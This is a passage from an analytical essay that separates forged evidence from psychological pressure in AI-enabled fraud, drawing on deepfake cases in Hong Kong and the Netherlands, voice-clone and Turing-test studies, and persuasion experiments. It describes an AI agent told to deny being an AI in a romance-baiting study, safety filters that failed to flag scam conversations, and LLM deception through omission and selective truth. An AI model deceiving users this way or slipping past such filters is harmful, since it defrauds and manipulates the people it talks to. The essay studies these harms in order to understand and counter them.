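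A careful reasoner with perfect false evidence is a counterexample. Suppose an accounts clerk gets a letter from a supplier about a change of bank details, and the letterhead and signature match the ones on file. She waits two days and rings the number she has used for years, but fraudsters have redirected the line, and a copy of the supplier's voice confirms the change. She asks about last month's order and hears the right answer, because the fraudsters have read the supplier's email, so she pays. Her reasoning was sound at each step, and the fraud worked only because she drew the conclusion her evidence supported. A clerk who ignored the evidence might have kept paying the old account out of habit and lost no money.

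El-Sayed and colleagues make much the same point about honest persuasion. They say that a person may act reasonably on what she knows and still do harm because she doesn't know enough, for example by giving a child a nutritious meal when she has no way of knowing about the child's allergy. If missing information leaves a person's rationality intact, it's hard to see why false information must always damage it.

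Their claim could mean only that deception keeps reasoning from reaching the truth, which is true by definition because a deceived person has a false belief. But that doesn't justify treating a forged letter and a panic attack as the same sort of problem. A course in critical thinking might help someone who panics, but it would do nothing for this clerk. Stopping after several sensible checks isn't irrational, even if no forgery is perfect and one more check would have exposed the fraud, because everyone has to stop checking at some point.

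Cohen (2018), in *Manipulation and Deception*, describes the difference more accurately. Deception supplies judgement with wrong data, while misleading manipulation interferes with how judgement works. To illustrate the latter, he imagines a company that makes its tranquillisers blue because people associate blue with calm. Buyers wrongly come to believe that the pills are stronger than a rival's otherwise identical orange ones. The company has not lied, since a pill's colour is neither true nor false, but it has exploited a bias.

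This is the clearest "two kinds" account, although Cohen prefers to count deception as a distinct subset of manipulation. It separates two effects, and one forged artifact can have both. The voice the mother hears gives her false data about who is speaking. If the voice is also sobbing, it may keep her from thinking about anything else.

Tarsney (2024), in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, defines both deception and manipulation by what a person would endorse in semi-ideal conditions, where she has all the available information relevant to a question and adequate time to think. A statement is deceptive if it tends to move her beliefs away from those she would endorse in such conditions, and manipulative if it tends to move her behaviour away from what she would endorse in them. He designed these definitions for AI systems, so they don't depend on whether the speaker has intentions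 or on whether an outsider judges the person's beliefs to be true.

The bail call is both deceptive and manipulative by these definitions, and so is almost any fraud that gets money out of people by changing what they believe. That suits Tarsney's aim of holding AI-generated content to a stricter standard than people usually apply to each other, but it does not show how much the false belief contributed to the fraud's success. His notion of available information also fits private frauds awkwardly. He means information available to humanity as a whole, such as what is on the public internet, which does not include the fact that one young man is asleep in his flat. The mother might still change her mind in semi-ideal conditions, because descriptions of this type of fraud are public.

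### Two questions to ask about a fraud

To separate the false belief from the weakness, it helps to hold the victim's evidence fixed and then to imagine that the story was true. That gives two tests:

- The careful-person test: would a careful person with the same evidence and the same amount of time have complied?
- The true-premise test: would complying have been sensible if the premise had been true?

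Both tests resemble ideas in the works above, though neither appears there in this form. The careful-person test is close to Cohen's distinction because it depends on whether bad data would have been enough to mislead a judgement that was working well. The true-premise test resembles a 2021 definition by Kenton and colleagues, which Tarsney quotes and which derives from research on animal communication. Part of that definition is that the receiver of a signal responds in a way that would be appropriate if the signal meant what it seems to mean, but it does not.

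The answers can combine in four ways.

| | Complying would have been sensible if the premise were true | Complying would not have been sensible even then |
|---|---|---|
| A careful person would have complied | The false evidence was enough | Rare; it usually means that the victim relied on some further falsehood |
| A careful person would have refused or checked | A false premise, and something that kept the victim from checking it | A weakness that could have cost the victim money in an honest deal too |

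The deceived clerk belongs in the top left. The bail call is harder to place. If the son really had been in custody and 6,000 dollars would have freed him, paying would have been sensible for a mother who could afford it. Whether a careful person would have paid depends on what she could check within the hour.

Suppose the mother can't check anything and would give 20,000 dollars to get her son out of trouble. Paying 6,000 is then worthwhile if she thinks the story is more than 30% likely, since 6,000 is 30% of 20,000. She could believe the call was probably a fraud and still be right to pay. Now suppose she can ring her son's own number. Ringing him takes a minute and might settle the matter, so it makes no sense to pay before trying. The careful person would have rung and the mother didn't, so the bail call belongs in the bottom left of the table. But if her son had slept through the ringing,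 she would have been almost back where she started, because an unanswered phone is consistent with an arrest.

A fake executive's request can move from one part of the table to another over time. An employee who has just seen his finance chief and several colleagues on a video call has strong evidence of who gave the order, and in early 2024 even a careful person might have made the first payment. But the transfers in the Hong Kong fraud went on for a week, which left plenty of time to ask someone. The result of the true-premise test depends on the firm's rules. If large payments need a second signature, paying without one is a mistake even when the order is real, and the employee has been too deferential. If the finance chief can order such payments alone, obeying a real order would have been proper.

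The main difficulty with a fake investment is deciding what the premise is. If the premise is that the fund will certainly double the customer's money in a month, investing everything would be sensible if it were true, so any amount of greed would pass the test. The premise should therefore be a claim about facts, for example that the fund exists, holds certain assets and has had certain returns. A modest investment may then pass the test. Somebody who borrows against her house to invest more has taken a risk that would be foolish even with an honest fund, so something besides the false premise moved her. A careful person would probably also have looked the firm up with the regulator before sending any money, which would put this customer in the bottom right.

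The careful-person test can show that a victim failed to do what a careful person would have done, but not why. She may have been tired, and a fraudster who merely got lucky has not exploited a weakness. Exploitation also requires that the fraudster did something to produce or use the lapse, such as telling the mother to keep the matter from the boy's father.

The test also depends on what people know at the time. After recorded deepfake meetings have been in the news, a careful employee will treat a video call as weaker evidence than before. The same payment might then count as a lapse rather than an honest mistake, even though neither the forgery nor the employee's psychology has changed. Anyone who applies the test to old cases has to judge the victims by what people knew then.

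### Ordinary trust and invented deadlines

Employees who do what their finance chief asks are usually right to do so. If, for example, one in a thousand requests that seem to come from him is fake, an employee who trusts them all will be right 999 times out of a thousand. When a fraudster impersonates him, the employee's trust is still reasonable, but it rests on a false belief about who is asking. People who write about fraud often say that fake executives exploit "authority bias", but in many cases that term is wrong, because a bias leads people into error and this trust usually doesn't.

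If one request in a thousand is fake, a request for 200 dollars carries an expected loss of 20 cents, which doesn't justify spending five minutes calling back. A request for 25 million dollars carries an expected loss of 25,000 dollars, which clearly does. An employee who doesn't check the larger request may be right about how often his boss's orders are real, but he hasn't allowed for how much is at stake.

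Deference may still explain why he doesn't ring to check, because checking can feel like an accusation. One way to tell deference from trust is to ask what he would do if the real finance chief gave an order that was plainly foolish or against the rules. If he would object, he trusts his boss within reasonable limits, and the fraud relied mainly on the false identity. If he would obey anyway, he has a weakness that an honest but incompetent boss could also trigger. Faden, Beauchamp and King's patient has this weakness, since he gives in to a real doctor who has told him nothing false. Nobody can tell whether a fraud relied on trust or deference without knowing how the victim behaves towards real superiors.

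Affection raises the same problem. Someone who sends money for a partner's hospital bill is doing what loving partners do, and her love is not a cognitive error even if the partner doesn't exist. But if she would also have given her savings to a real partner who kept inventing emergencies, she was vulnerable before she saw any forged content.

Urgency is harder still to classify. A deadline can frighten people and narrow their attention, which makes them reason worse, but it also leaves them less time to gather evidence, which would hamper even someone who stayed calm. The careful-person test assumes the same deadline the victim faced, so victims aren't blamed for missing evidence that nobody could have gathered in time.

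An experiment could separate two effects of a deadline: keeping people ignorant and clouding their judgement. Suppose 40% of people comply with a fraudulent request when they have ten minutes to decide, 30% comply when they have a day but no way to find anything out, and 5% comply when they have a day and a telephone. Extra time to think would have lowered compliance by 10 points, and the chance to gather evidence by another 25. The deadline would therefore have worked mostly by keeping people ignorant. These figures are invented, and a real experiment might find that clouded judgement matters more.

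Fraudsters usually invent the deadline too, which makes it part of the false premise. If the mother's son had needed bail within the hour, she would have been right to hurry. The same applies to secrecy, since real acquisitions are often confidential and a good employee keeps quiet about them. Much of what looks like weakness in these frauds is therefore a reasonable reaction to something untrue. In the bail call, the mother's clearest remaining lapse was that she had a minute to ring her son and didn't.

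In both the bail call and the Hong Kong case, the pressure also keeps the victim away from anyone who could expose the forgery. This complicates the layers view, in which the forgery is the means of applying pressure.

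## Can either one do harm without the other?

In the bail call and the Hong Kong case, forgery and pressure supported each other. Other crimes use only one of them, and some use neither. The table below gives a real case of each combination.

| | No psychological exploitation | Psychological exploitation |
|---|---|---|
| **Forged artifact** | A Hong Kong group passes banks' face checks with altered identity cards | Fraudsters stage a video meeting and press an Arup employee to pay |
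| **No forged artifact** | An advertiser in Amsterdam offers a flat to let and collects copies of applicants' identity documents | A caller in the Netherlands invents an emergency and gets more than €569,000 |

### Forgeries aimed at a machine

Many banks let people open an account on a phone. The applicant photographs an identity document and takes a selfie, and software checks whether the document looks genuine and whether the two faces match. A fraudster with someone else's document can therefore alter the portrait to match a face he can show the camera, or alter the selfie to match the portrait.

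The Hong Kong Government's *LCQ13*, a written reply to the city's legislature in June 2026, describes a Hong Kong group that used deepfake technology to replace the portraits on identity cards that the owners had reported lost. The group passed the facial recognition checks of online banking systems, opened 19 accounts, and used the cards to apply for loans and credit cards. The fraud involved about HK$220,000 (roughly US$28,000). Police arrested 23 people in an operation that began in October 2025.

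An earlier group in the city swapped faces during the check instead. The Standard's *Six arrested for defrauding HK$200,000 using deepfake face swap program* reports that the group opened 54 accounts with cards stolen from at least eight people. It also submitted up to 90 loan applications, but lenders approved only four, so fooling the face check was evidently not enough to get credit.

Prosecutors in Amsterdam accused a man of using doctored images of his own face to open 46 accounts at the bank ABN AMRO in other people's names. The bank began to investigate after one application paired a woman's identity document with a selfie of a man, according to DutchNews.nl's *Man opened 46 bank accounts using deepfakes and stolen IDs* (2026). The defendant told the court he knew nothing about the deepfakes.

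Forgeries that fool face-matching software in identity checks are clear cases of forgery without psychological exploitation, because nobody can hurry, flatter or frighten software. FinCEN (2024), an alert from the US Treasury bureau that collects banks' reports of suspicious activity, describes such frauds at length. It also repeats an argument from the Department of Homeland Security that the threat of deepfakes comes from people's natural inclination to believe what they see, not from the technology. That may be true of disinformation, but it doesn't explain these frauds.

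People do get deceived at other stages of these frauds. Some of the documents in the Amsterdam case came from people who had answered a flat advert on Marktplaats, a Dutch classifieds site, and sent a copy of their identity document when asked. If a bank insists on a live check, a fraudster may claim repeated technical problems or ask to switch to another way of communicating. FinCEN also reports that criminals have used accounts opened with suspected AI-generated identities to launder the proceeds of other frauds, including authorised payment fraud.

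Identity-check fraud is one part of a larger business of deceiving people, and a supporter of the layers view could point to this. But on that view, the forgery also delivers the pressure, and here it doesn't. The altered portrait gets the fraudster a bank account. If he uses the account to collect money from a frightened mother, she never sees the portrait.

### Forgeries that could satisfy a careful person

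The deceived accounts clerk was a hypothetical example, but fraudsters do forge letters from real firms. In NL Times' *Five teens arrested in elaborate phishing scam hitting ABN Amro clients*, investigators describe registered letters that appeared to come from the bank and contained a QR code leading to a counterfeit banking site, which collected the clients' login details. A registered letter is better evidence than an email that a message is genuine, because it costs more to send and criminals rarely use one. It can also deceive people without rushing them. A very careful client would still have typed in the bank's usual address instead of scanning the code, so this case only just passes the careful-person test.

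It would be easier to tell in court whether forged content can do harm without psychological exploitation. Bengio and colleagues mention researchers' concern that deepfakes could make court evidence less reliable. A judge has time, hears both sides and can call an expert, so if a forged recording misled her, panic would be an unlikely explanation.

Documented cases of this sort are harder to find than frauds on identity checks. They may be rare, or a forgery good enough to satisfy careful people may be less likely to be discovered.

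### Fake images that deceive nobody

In September 2025, Dutch police arrested a 43-year-old man on suspicion of making fake sexual videos and sharing them in WhatsApp groups. According to NL Times' *Man from Overbetuwe accused of creating sexual deepfakes; 130 victims reported* (2025), 130 victims had gone to the police. Such images extend beyond a few notorious cases. Bengio and colleagues cite a survey of more than 16,000 people in ten countries, in which 2.2% said someone had generated intimate images of them without their consent.

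Some of the harm from forged content depends on deception. An employer who mistakes a fake video for a real one may decide not to hire the woman in it. But schools have reported pupils using "nudify" apps to make and share sexual images of their classmates. A girl shown in such an image is humiliated even if every pupil who sees it knows an app made it.

These cases show that fake content can be a hazard of its own. They are weaker evidence that forgery and manipulation are separate forms of deception, because an image that nobody presents as real is a deepfake but not a forgery. The wrong is the sexual use of someone's likeness without her consent, and legislators can ban that whether or not anybody believed the picture. Counting such images as evidence for the two-hazards view of fraud would confuse whether synthetic images can do harm with whether false evidence can do harm without psychological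 pressure.

### Pressure without a forgery

A blackmailer who has a genuine intimate recording doesn't need a fake, or even a lie, because he can publish it. This is one form of sextortion, the crime of threatening to publish intimate images to get money, more images or sexual acts. NL Times' *Sextortion suspect gets 6.5 years for online sex abuse* (2024) reports that a Dutch court sentenced a 25-year-old man to six and a half years in prison for sextortion of 30 girls, 28 of them minors, and that the authorities linked him to 172 victims in all. The court treated the crimes as online sexual abuse, so at least some of the images were presumably genuine, although he may have lied to get them.

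Hong Kong police count "naked chat" as a type of internet blackmail. The name suggests that victims undressed on camera and that the blackmailers kept real recordings. The Hong Kong Legislative Council's *Work Related to Safeguarding Information Security* (2026) lists 1,312 such cases in 2025 and 318 in the first five months of 2026. Police received 2,143 blackmail reports of all kinds over the same 17 months, according to the Hong Kong Government's *LCQ11*. If the two counts are comparable, naked chat made up about three-quarters of the total. However, police don't record how many blackmail cases involved AI, so some of the images may have been fake.

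A woman blackmailed with a fabricated picture of herself usually knows that it is fake. She may pay anyway because she fears that her family will believe it or that strangers will enjoy it. The forgery delivers the pressure, as in the layers view, but without deceiving her about the picture.

More often, a fraudster who has no forgery relies on a lie. NL Times' *Alkmaar man must only repay €5,010 after half-million-euro phone scam, court rules* (2026) describes a victim who got a phone call in November 2023 about an emergency that required immediate action. By that account, the caller's story was enough to persuade the victim to transfer more than €569,000.

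Businesses can also exploit customers while delivering what they sold. *Exploring the "Banality" of Deception in Generative AI* (Narwane, Gunawan and Kollnig, 2026) discusses research on "dark patterns", design tricks that lead people into choices they didn't intend. A dark pattern can leave a shopper paying for a subscription that is real but unwanted.

Narwane and her colleagues are more concerned about chatbots, where there may be no particular trick. They discuss *Raine v. OpenAI*, a lawsuit in which the parents of a teenager who died by suicide allege that ChatGPT became his main source of companionship, reinforced his emotional dependence and discouraged him from seeking help from family or professionals. These allegations are not court findings, but if they are correct, the harm involved no forged artifact.

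Narwane and colleagues call this kind of influence "banal deception", because the user comes to treat the software as an emotional partner. But people can know that a chatbot is a program and still depend on it. "Exploitation" is also a slightly awkward word, since the developers may not have wanted anyone to become dependent. It fits best where a company tunes a product for engagement and the tuning works by playing on loneliness. Bengio and colleagues cite multiple studies which found that products optimised in this way can foster psychological dependence.

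Selective truth is harder to classify. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides deceptive output from language models into three kinds. Fabrication produces false content, omission leaves out relevant truths, and "pragmatic distortion" misleads through true statements, for example through emphasis. Suppose a chatbot tells a customer that a fund gained 40% last year, but not that it lost 60% the year before. An investor who put in $100 two years ago would now have $56. The chatbot's statement is true, but the customer may well conclude that the fund has done well.

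An adviser who leaves out a fund's large loss takes advantage of the customer's reasonable assumption that an adviser would mention it. A careful customer with time to look up the fund's record would find the loss, but one without access to the record could reason well and still be misled. Selective truth can therefore act like a lie as well as like pressure, and it leaves a fact-checker with no false sentence to correct. Researchers also test for it less often than for fabrication. Shi and colleagues surveyed 50 benchmarks (standard tests for AI systems) and found that all of them tested fabrication, nine tested omission and only three touched on pragmatic distortion.

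### Invented people

Some frauds don't fit neatly in either row of the table. Suppose a man exchanges text messages for two months with "Anna", a widowed engineer working abroad, and then lends her 3,000 dollars for a hospital bill. A fraudster invented Anna, but he has not copied anyone's face or voice, and he never sends a photograph or a document.

It is more useful to describe Anna's messages as ordinary texts in which the fraudster lied, sent from the account they appear to come from, than as forgeries. They seem to come from a woman who never wrote them, but if that made them forgeries, then any lie about who is speaking would create a forged artifact, including a stranger's spoken claim to be a doctor.

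"Fabrication" is confusing here because it covers both a forged artifact and a bare lie. Only a forged artifact gives an expert something to inspect. She can compare the cloned voice in the bail call with recordings of the real son, look for traces of synthesis, or examine the file's history. Anna's messages have no original to compare them with. Software might detect that a language model wrote them, but honest people also use language models to write, and the fraudster could have typed the same lies himself. To expose Anna, somebody has to check a fact outside the messages, such as by asking her supposed employer whether she works there.

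Provenance records would help only if they included the sender's verified identity, and even then they would not help against a fraudster who uses his own name and lies about what he is selling.

Impersonating a real person by text falls somewhere in between. The Dutch district court Rechtbank Overijssel (2020) convicted two men of large-scale WhatsApp fraud in which they posed as relatives who urgently needed money. These messages count as forged artifacts because each one falsely appeared to come from a particular real person. The victim could also compare them with the relative's usual number and way of writing. But a short text contains little for an examiner to analyze, and a fraudster can explain an unfamiliar number by saying he has a new phone.

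A crime count can combine cases that involve forgery with cases that don't. Menterwolde.info's *Forse stijging incidenten met nepagenten in 2024* reports that Dutch police recorded 8,329 incidents involving fake police officers in 2024, up from 544 in 2023, and that most victims were over 70. The total doesn't separate impostors who show a counterfeit badge from those who only say they are officers, though both exploit people's trust in the police.

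A fraud can also rely on a bare lie, with no forged artifact and not much exploitation. The Amsterdam flat advert needed only a believable offer and a request that few people looking for a home would find surprising. By contrast, a judgment published on Rechtspraak.nl (2023) describes fraudsters who used Marktplaats and similar sites to approach mostly elderly victims, won their trust and then got into their bank accounts. The fraudsters chose those victims deliberately, which looks much more like exploiting a weakness.

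### How common the separate cases are

The two-hazards view predicts that many cases involve only forged content or only psychological exploitation. Nobody has tested this by sorting a representative set of cases, so the available counts give only a rough idea of how common such cases are.

The best-documented frauds that rely on forgery alone are those against identity checks, but their frequency is unknown. FinCEN saw reports of suspected deepfakes rise in 2023 and 2024 but didn't publish a total, and the Hong Kong Government says that police keep no breakdown of the methods identity thieves use. Infosecurity Magazine's *GenAI and Deepfakes Drive Digital Forgeries and Biometric Fraud* cites a claim by Entrust that deepfakes make up a fifth of biometric fraud attempts. Entrust sells identity checks, so it benefits from a high figure, and a share of attempts doesn't show how many succeeded.

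Exploitation without a forged artifact seems common, if the naked-chat cases mostly involved genuine recordings. Some of the fake-police incidents probably involved no forged artifact either, since an impostor cannot show a badge over the phone.

Frauds that use neither forged content nor psychological exploitation may also be common. About a third of the technology crimes that Hong Kong police recorded from January to May 2026 were e-shopping frauds (3,973 of 11,565). Many may have been simple lies about goods for sale, although a seller can also use a counterfeit website or a forged receipt.

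Police recorded no deepfake-related scams in those five months. Forgery may still have been common, because a counterfeit website is a forgery even if no AI was involved. Hong Kong's computer emergency team handled 9,764 phishing cases in the year to May 2026, 62% of all its incidents. The count of deepfake scams may also be too low, since a victim who never learns that a voice was cloned can't report it.

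These counts show that forgery and exploitation do not always occur together. But the clearest cases of forgery alone involve deceiving a machine, and the most widespread harm from synthetic images doesn't require deceiving anybody. Among frauds that persuade a person to pay, pressure without a forged artifact seems easy to find, but the reverse seems much rarer.

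## What do experiments show about the contribution of each?

Fraud reports can show whether a case involved a forgery, pressure or both, but not whether the victim would have paid if one had been missing. Experimenters can test this by changing one element and counting how many people still comply. Most experiments on AI-enabled deception have instead measured how well people spot fakes or how much a conversation changes their views, and only a few have recorded what people did.

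### How often people mistake a fake for the real thing

In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, a study cited by the International AI Safety Report, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) tested whether listeners mistake AI voice clones for the real speaker. They used a commercial service to clone the voices of 220 people from two recordings each, then played pairs of clips to 304 listeners and asked whether the same person was speaking in both. When one clip was real and the other was a clone of the same speaker, listeners answered "same" about 80% of the time. The typical listener gave that answer for only 11% of pairs that came from two different people with similar voices, so listeners weren't just answering "same" to everything.

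The clones were still a little less convincing than real recordings. About 59% of listeners answered "same" for every pair of real clips from one speaker, but only 27% did so for every pair of a real clip and a clone. The clips averaged about five seconds, and the listeners didn't know the speakers. A mother who hears a clone of her son's voice might notice more than these listeners did because she knows the voice, or less because of fear and a bad phone line.

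Nobody had told these listeners that some voices were artificial. Barrington and colleagues asked another 300 people directly whether single clips were real or AI-generated. These participants correctly identified 60.8% of the clones and 67.4% of the real voices, which is better than guessing but not much use in practice. Suppose a bank clerk takes 1,000 calls, ten of which use cloned voices. At these rates, she would suspect about six of the clones and 323 real customers, so about 98% of the callers she suspected would be real.

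Other work from 2025 and 2026 mostly agrees that people are poor at this, though estimates vary with the material. Researchers had reported that people judged AI-generated faces to be more human than photographs of real people. Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025), in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, tested for the same effect with voice clones and concluded that they had not yet reached that point. *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection* (2026) calls the recent gain in naturalness a step change that makes it possible to mislead both listeners and automated systems.

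*From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey of threats from generative AI, concludes that people's accuracy at detecting AI-generated content is consistently at or near chance across text, images, audio and video. But its example for images is a Microsoft study in which people recognised AI-generated pictures 62% of the time, clearly above the 50% they would get by guessing. Ashraf cites a meta-analysis that found an average accuracy of about 55.5%. Barrington and colleagues mention a large study with much higher accuracy, in which viewers told fabricated political speeches from real ones at least 80% of the time, and they point out that most viewers know politicians' voices and manner well.

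According to the International AI Safety Report, people judged OpenAI's GPT-4o model to be human 77% of the time after a five-minute text conversation, in a 2025 conference paper by Cameron Jones and three colleagues. The paper used a version of the Turing test, in which an interrogator exchanges messages with an unseen partner and then decides whether it was a person or a machine.

A percentage like this means little without the figure for real people. In an earlier preprint with the same title as the conference paper, *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2024) ran the test with 500 participants and an older model. Interrogators had become so wary that they judged actual humans to be human only 67% of the time. They judged GPT-4 to be human 54% of the time and a simple chatbot from the 1960s 22% of the time.

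The results also depend on the set-up. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) had each interrogator talk to a person and a machine at the same time and then pick out the person. Interrogators mistook GPT-4.5 for the person 73% of the time when it had instructions to adopt a humanlike persona. They mistook GPT-4o, the baseline, for the person only 21% of the time, although it had passed for human in 77% of conversations in the other study. Having a real person for comparison probably made the machine easier to spot, and the instructions given to each model probably made a difference too.

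### Why failing to spot a fake is not the same as paying

Participants in these studies only had to say who or what they thought they were hearing. A fraudster needs the victim to believe the story as well as the voice, decide to act on it, and do so before checking.

As an invented example, suppose 80% of mothers who got the bail call thought the voice was their son's, half of those believed he had been arrested, and a fifth of the believers paid without calling anyone. Then 8% of the mothers would pay. A perfect clone that fooled all of them would raise this to 10%, while halving the share of believers who pay without calling anyone would cut it to 4%. Forgeries could therefore become nearly undetectable without making fraud much more successful.

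People can also pay without being fooled, as the hopeful gamblers in the Office of Fair Trading's research did.

Detection rates in these experiments could be higher or lower than in real fraud. Jones and Bergen think their 2024 results probably understate how often people are deceived in ordinary life, because their interrogators were looking for a machine and most people who answer a message are not. But a short clip in a listening test lacks the strange phone number or sudden request for money that might make a real target suspicious.

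Ashraf concludes from the 55.5% figure that "the perception layer has already failed". The figure shows that people are bad at recognising fakes, but it does not measure how much a convincing fake raises their chance of complying.

### A week of friendly messages

*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) measured compliance in a study of romance baiting, a fraud in which someone befriends or courts the victim by text for weeks and then steers them into a fake investment.

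The researchers recruited 36 volunteers, mostly from a university community. Four took part only in a pilot and ten withdrew, which left 22. The researchers told participants they would get to know two people on WhatsApp over seven days, and asked them to spend at least 15 minutes a day with each. One partner was a university recruit who had received six hours of training. The other was an AI agent, built mainly on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and instructed to deny being an AI. The agent delayed its replies, added small typing errors and sent a new message if the conversation lapsed. Both partners had invented backgrounds and followed an agenda based on real fraudsters' playbooks. Neither partner could send voice notes, pictures or video.

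On the seventh day, each partner tried to persuade the participant to install a harmless app. Of the participants, 46% installed the app the AI recommended and 18% installed the one the human recommended. Ashraf cites these figures as the compliance rates of a "scam agent". The researchers did design the agent as one, but nobody asked the participants for money. Gressel and colleagues point out that the rates do not predict how many people would lose money to a real fraud.

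The percentages correspond to about ten people who installed the AI's app and four who installed the human's. Gressel and colleagues call the difference significant but report no test of it. Each participant received both requests, so a test would depend on the people who installed only one of the two apps. If all four who installed the human's app also installed the AI's, then six people installed only the AI's app and nobody installed only the human's. A split that uneven would occur about 3% of the time if the two partners were equally persuasive. If one person installed only the human's app, the split would be seven to one and the probability would be 7%, above the usual 5% threshold. The evidence that participants trusted the AI more is stronger, because the difference in overall trust scores was significant (p = 0.007).

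Other features of the study could explain part of the gap. The AI recommended a productivity app and the humans recommended a puzzle app, each with a different pretext. Participants also sent 70% to 80% of their messages to the AI. The AI may have won their trust by being good at conversation or just by always being available and interested, and one participant called it "almost addictive". The human partners lacked a criminal's months of practice and didn't face the threat of violence that drives many workers in this trade, so real fraudsters might do better than 18%.

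Both partners used a false identity, and neither used forged media. They differed in how they conducted the friendship, so the study suggests that conversation alone can make a large difference to compliance when the false premise stays much the same. The study can't show how much the false identity contributed, because no participant had an openly artificial partner. It is also unclear whether the AI exploited a weakness. Trying an app that a friend recommends is sensible if the friend is real, so the participants pass the true-premise test.

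After the researchers revealed that one partner had been an AI, 20 of the 22 participants correctly said which. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight, since people reinterpret small oddities once they know there was something to find. Some participants may instead have half noticed and not minded. Either way, most had enough evidence to identify the AI and still trusted it more than the human.

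Between 2022 and 2025, the researchers also interviewed 145 people who had worked in fraud compounds in Southeast Asia. Of these, 115 were low-level workers, most of them survivors of human trafficking, and 30 were managers, money launderers and other specialists. In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff made first contact and built trust, and senior staff then took over to get the money.

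From late 2024 the researchers asked 34 insiders about AI, and all said workers used ChatGPT daily to polish messages, translate them or draft replies. At least three-quarters also described forged media, such as brief video calls in which a worker's face was swapped to match the persona. In these frauds, a few minutes of forgery support a relationship built over weeks of text messages. The forgery removes a doubt that could have ended the deception, much as the video meeting did at Arup, but the messages create the emotional attachment. The researchers found their interviewees through charities, survivor networks and contacts in the field, so these proportions may not hold across the industry.

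In a separate test, Gressel and colleagues checked whether safety filters could detect romance-baiting conversations, and reported a detection rate of 0.0%. They had a language model write 250 conversations, each covering a week of the friendly stages before any money changes hands, and ran them through filters from OpenAI, Google and Meta. The filters flagged some conversations, up to 18.8% in OpenAI's case, but always for reasons unrelated to the scam. One filter, for example, classified a teasing compliment as harassment. By contrast, Meta's filter flagged 97.6% of invented tax scams, which used threats and urgency.

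OpenAI's and Google's filters mainly check for abusive language, so their failure is not surprising. The result for Meta's filter is more informative because it shows that the same filter can catch open threats but miss a patient, friendly approach. But the friendly stage may contain very little to catch, since an honest friend could send most of the same messages.

### Persuading people to give money

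Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 6,923 participants in total. In three of them, an AI system or a human tried to change the participant's opinion on a question of British policy through text conversation. The AI systems were more persuasive than every group of humans tested against them, including champion debaters, whom they beat by 4.6 points on a 100-point scale of agreement. Participants did not know whether their partner was a human or an AI, and the researchers did not ask them to guess.

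In the fourth experiment, 2,888 people had a text conversation and then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children. Some talked about the charity with Claude Opus 4.6 and some with one of 18 professional fundraisers. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated. Compared with the control group, the fundraisers raised the average donation by about 7 pence and the AI by about 21 pence. When the researchers offered a new bonus about four and a half months later, they could not detect an effect from either the fundraisers or the AI.

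The donation request is better evidence about money than the app request, because participants gave up something of their own. It was still very different from fraud. The sums were tiny, the charity was real, and the researchers had told the AI to describe what a donation achieves, so there was no false premise about where the money went and no deadline.

In the three experiments on opinions, the AI's advantage seems to have come from the number of factual claims it could fit into a conversation. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its factual claims fell from about 37 to 12 per conversation, and it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching.

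The claims did not have to be true to persuade people. The total number of claims predicted how far people changed their minds better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were also hardly more likely to suspect a partner of making things up when more of its claims were wrong. A fraudster could use this ability to support one lie with thirty others. This would strengthen the false premise and exploit people's limited attention, because few people can check thirty claims during a chat.

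Hackenburg and colleagues can't say why making more claims is more persuasive. Each claim might add a little evidence, or a longer list might be more likely to include an argument that matters to a particular person. People might also take the number of arguments as a sign of a strong case. In the first two explanations, people respond to what they think they have learned, as a careful person might, but in the third they rely on a shortcut that anyone with a fast enough machine can exploit. So even this large and careful experiment does not show how much of the influence is psychological exploitation.

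### Emails with more or less pressure

Phishing researchers can vary pressure directly by sending people imitation phishing emails, some of which claim authority or set a deadline. They record who clicks, but the results conflict.

In some studies, pressure worked. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026) describes a 2018 experiment by Williams, Hinds and Joinson in which authority and urgency both made employees more likely to click, with authority having the larger effect. *A Survey on the Principles of Persuasion as a Social Engineering Strategy* (2024) describes another, by De Bona and Paci, in which urgency was more effective than authority. *Exploring User Risk Factors and Target Groups for Phishing Victimization in Pakistan* (2025) reports average susceptibility of 0.695 for emails with urgent wording and 0.529 for emails without it. The study tested this difference with Levene's test, which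 compares the spread of two sets of results rather than their averages, so its very small p-value doesn't establish that the averages differ.

In other studies, pressure had no meaningful effect or backfired. An experiment with 2,624 students at a university in the American Midwest, also in *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, found that authority reduced compliance. *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025) followed a programme of test emails and training for 12 months and found no meaningful link between authority or urgency and unsafe behaviour. The paper suggests that people had grown used to such messages.

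These studies differ in their participants, wording and training, so we should expect some disagreement. But pressure in a single email may also give people who believe the message a stronger motive to act and people who are unsure a reason to doubt it. *A Survey on the Principles of Persuasion as a Social Engineering Strategy* includes a study in which emails that combined authority with scarcity aroused the most suspicion, even when they were genuine.

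If so, the effect of pressure should depend on how good the forgery is. Suppose 30% of employees believe a plain email faked to look like it came from their finance chief, and 20% of those believers send the money, so 6% of all employees comply. Adding a demand for secrecy cuts belief to 15% but raises compliance among believers to 35%, so overall compliance falls slightly, to about 5%. Now suppose the finance chief is faked in a convincing video meeting, which 90% believe. The same demand cuts belief only to 85% and again raises compliance among believers to 35%, so overall compliance rises from 18% to about 30%.

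This would explain why the demand for secrecy made the Arup employee suspicious when it came by email but did not stop him from paying after the meeting. It would also support the layers view, because the pressure would need the forgery to work. However, the numbers are made up, and the phishing studies did not vary forgery quality in a way that would test the idea.

### Emails with a better or worse story

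Some phishing experiments have varied how well the false premise fits the recipient's life. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* describes one in which researchers sent eight versions of an email to 7,225 undergraduates. The average click rate was 13.3%, but 37.3% clicked when the email threatened their course registration. That email applied pressure, but it was also about something students really do have to worry about, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two.

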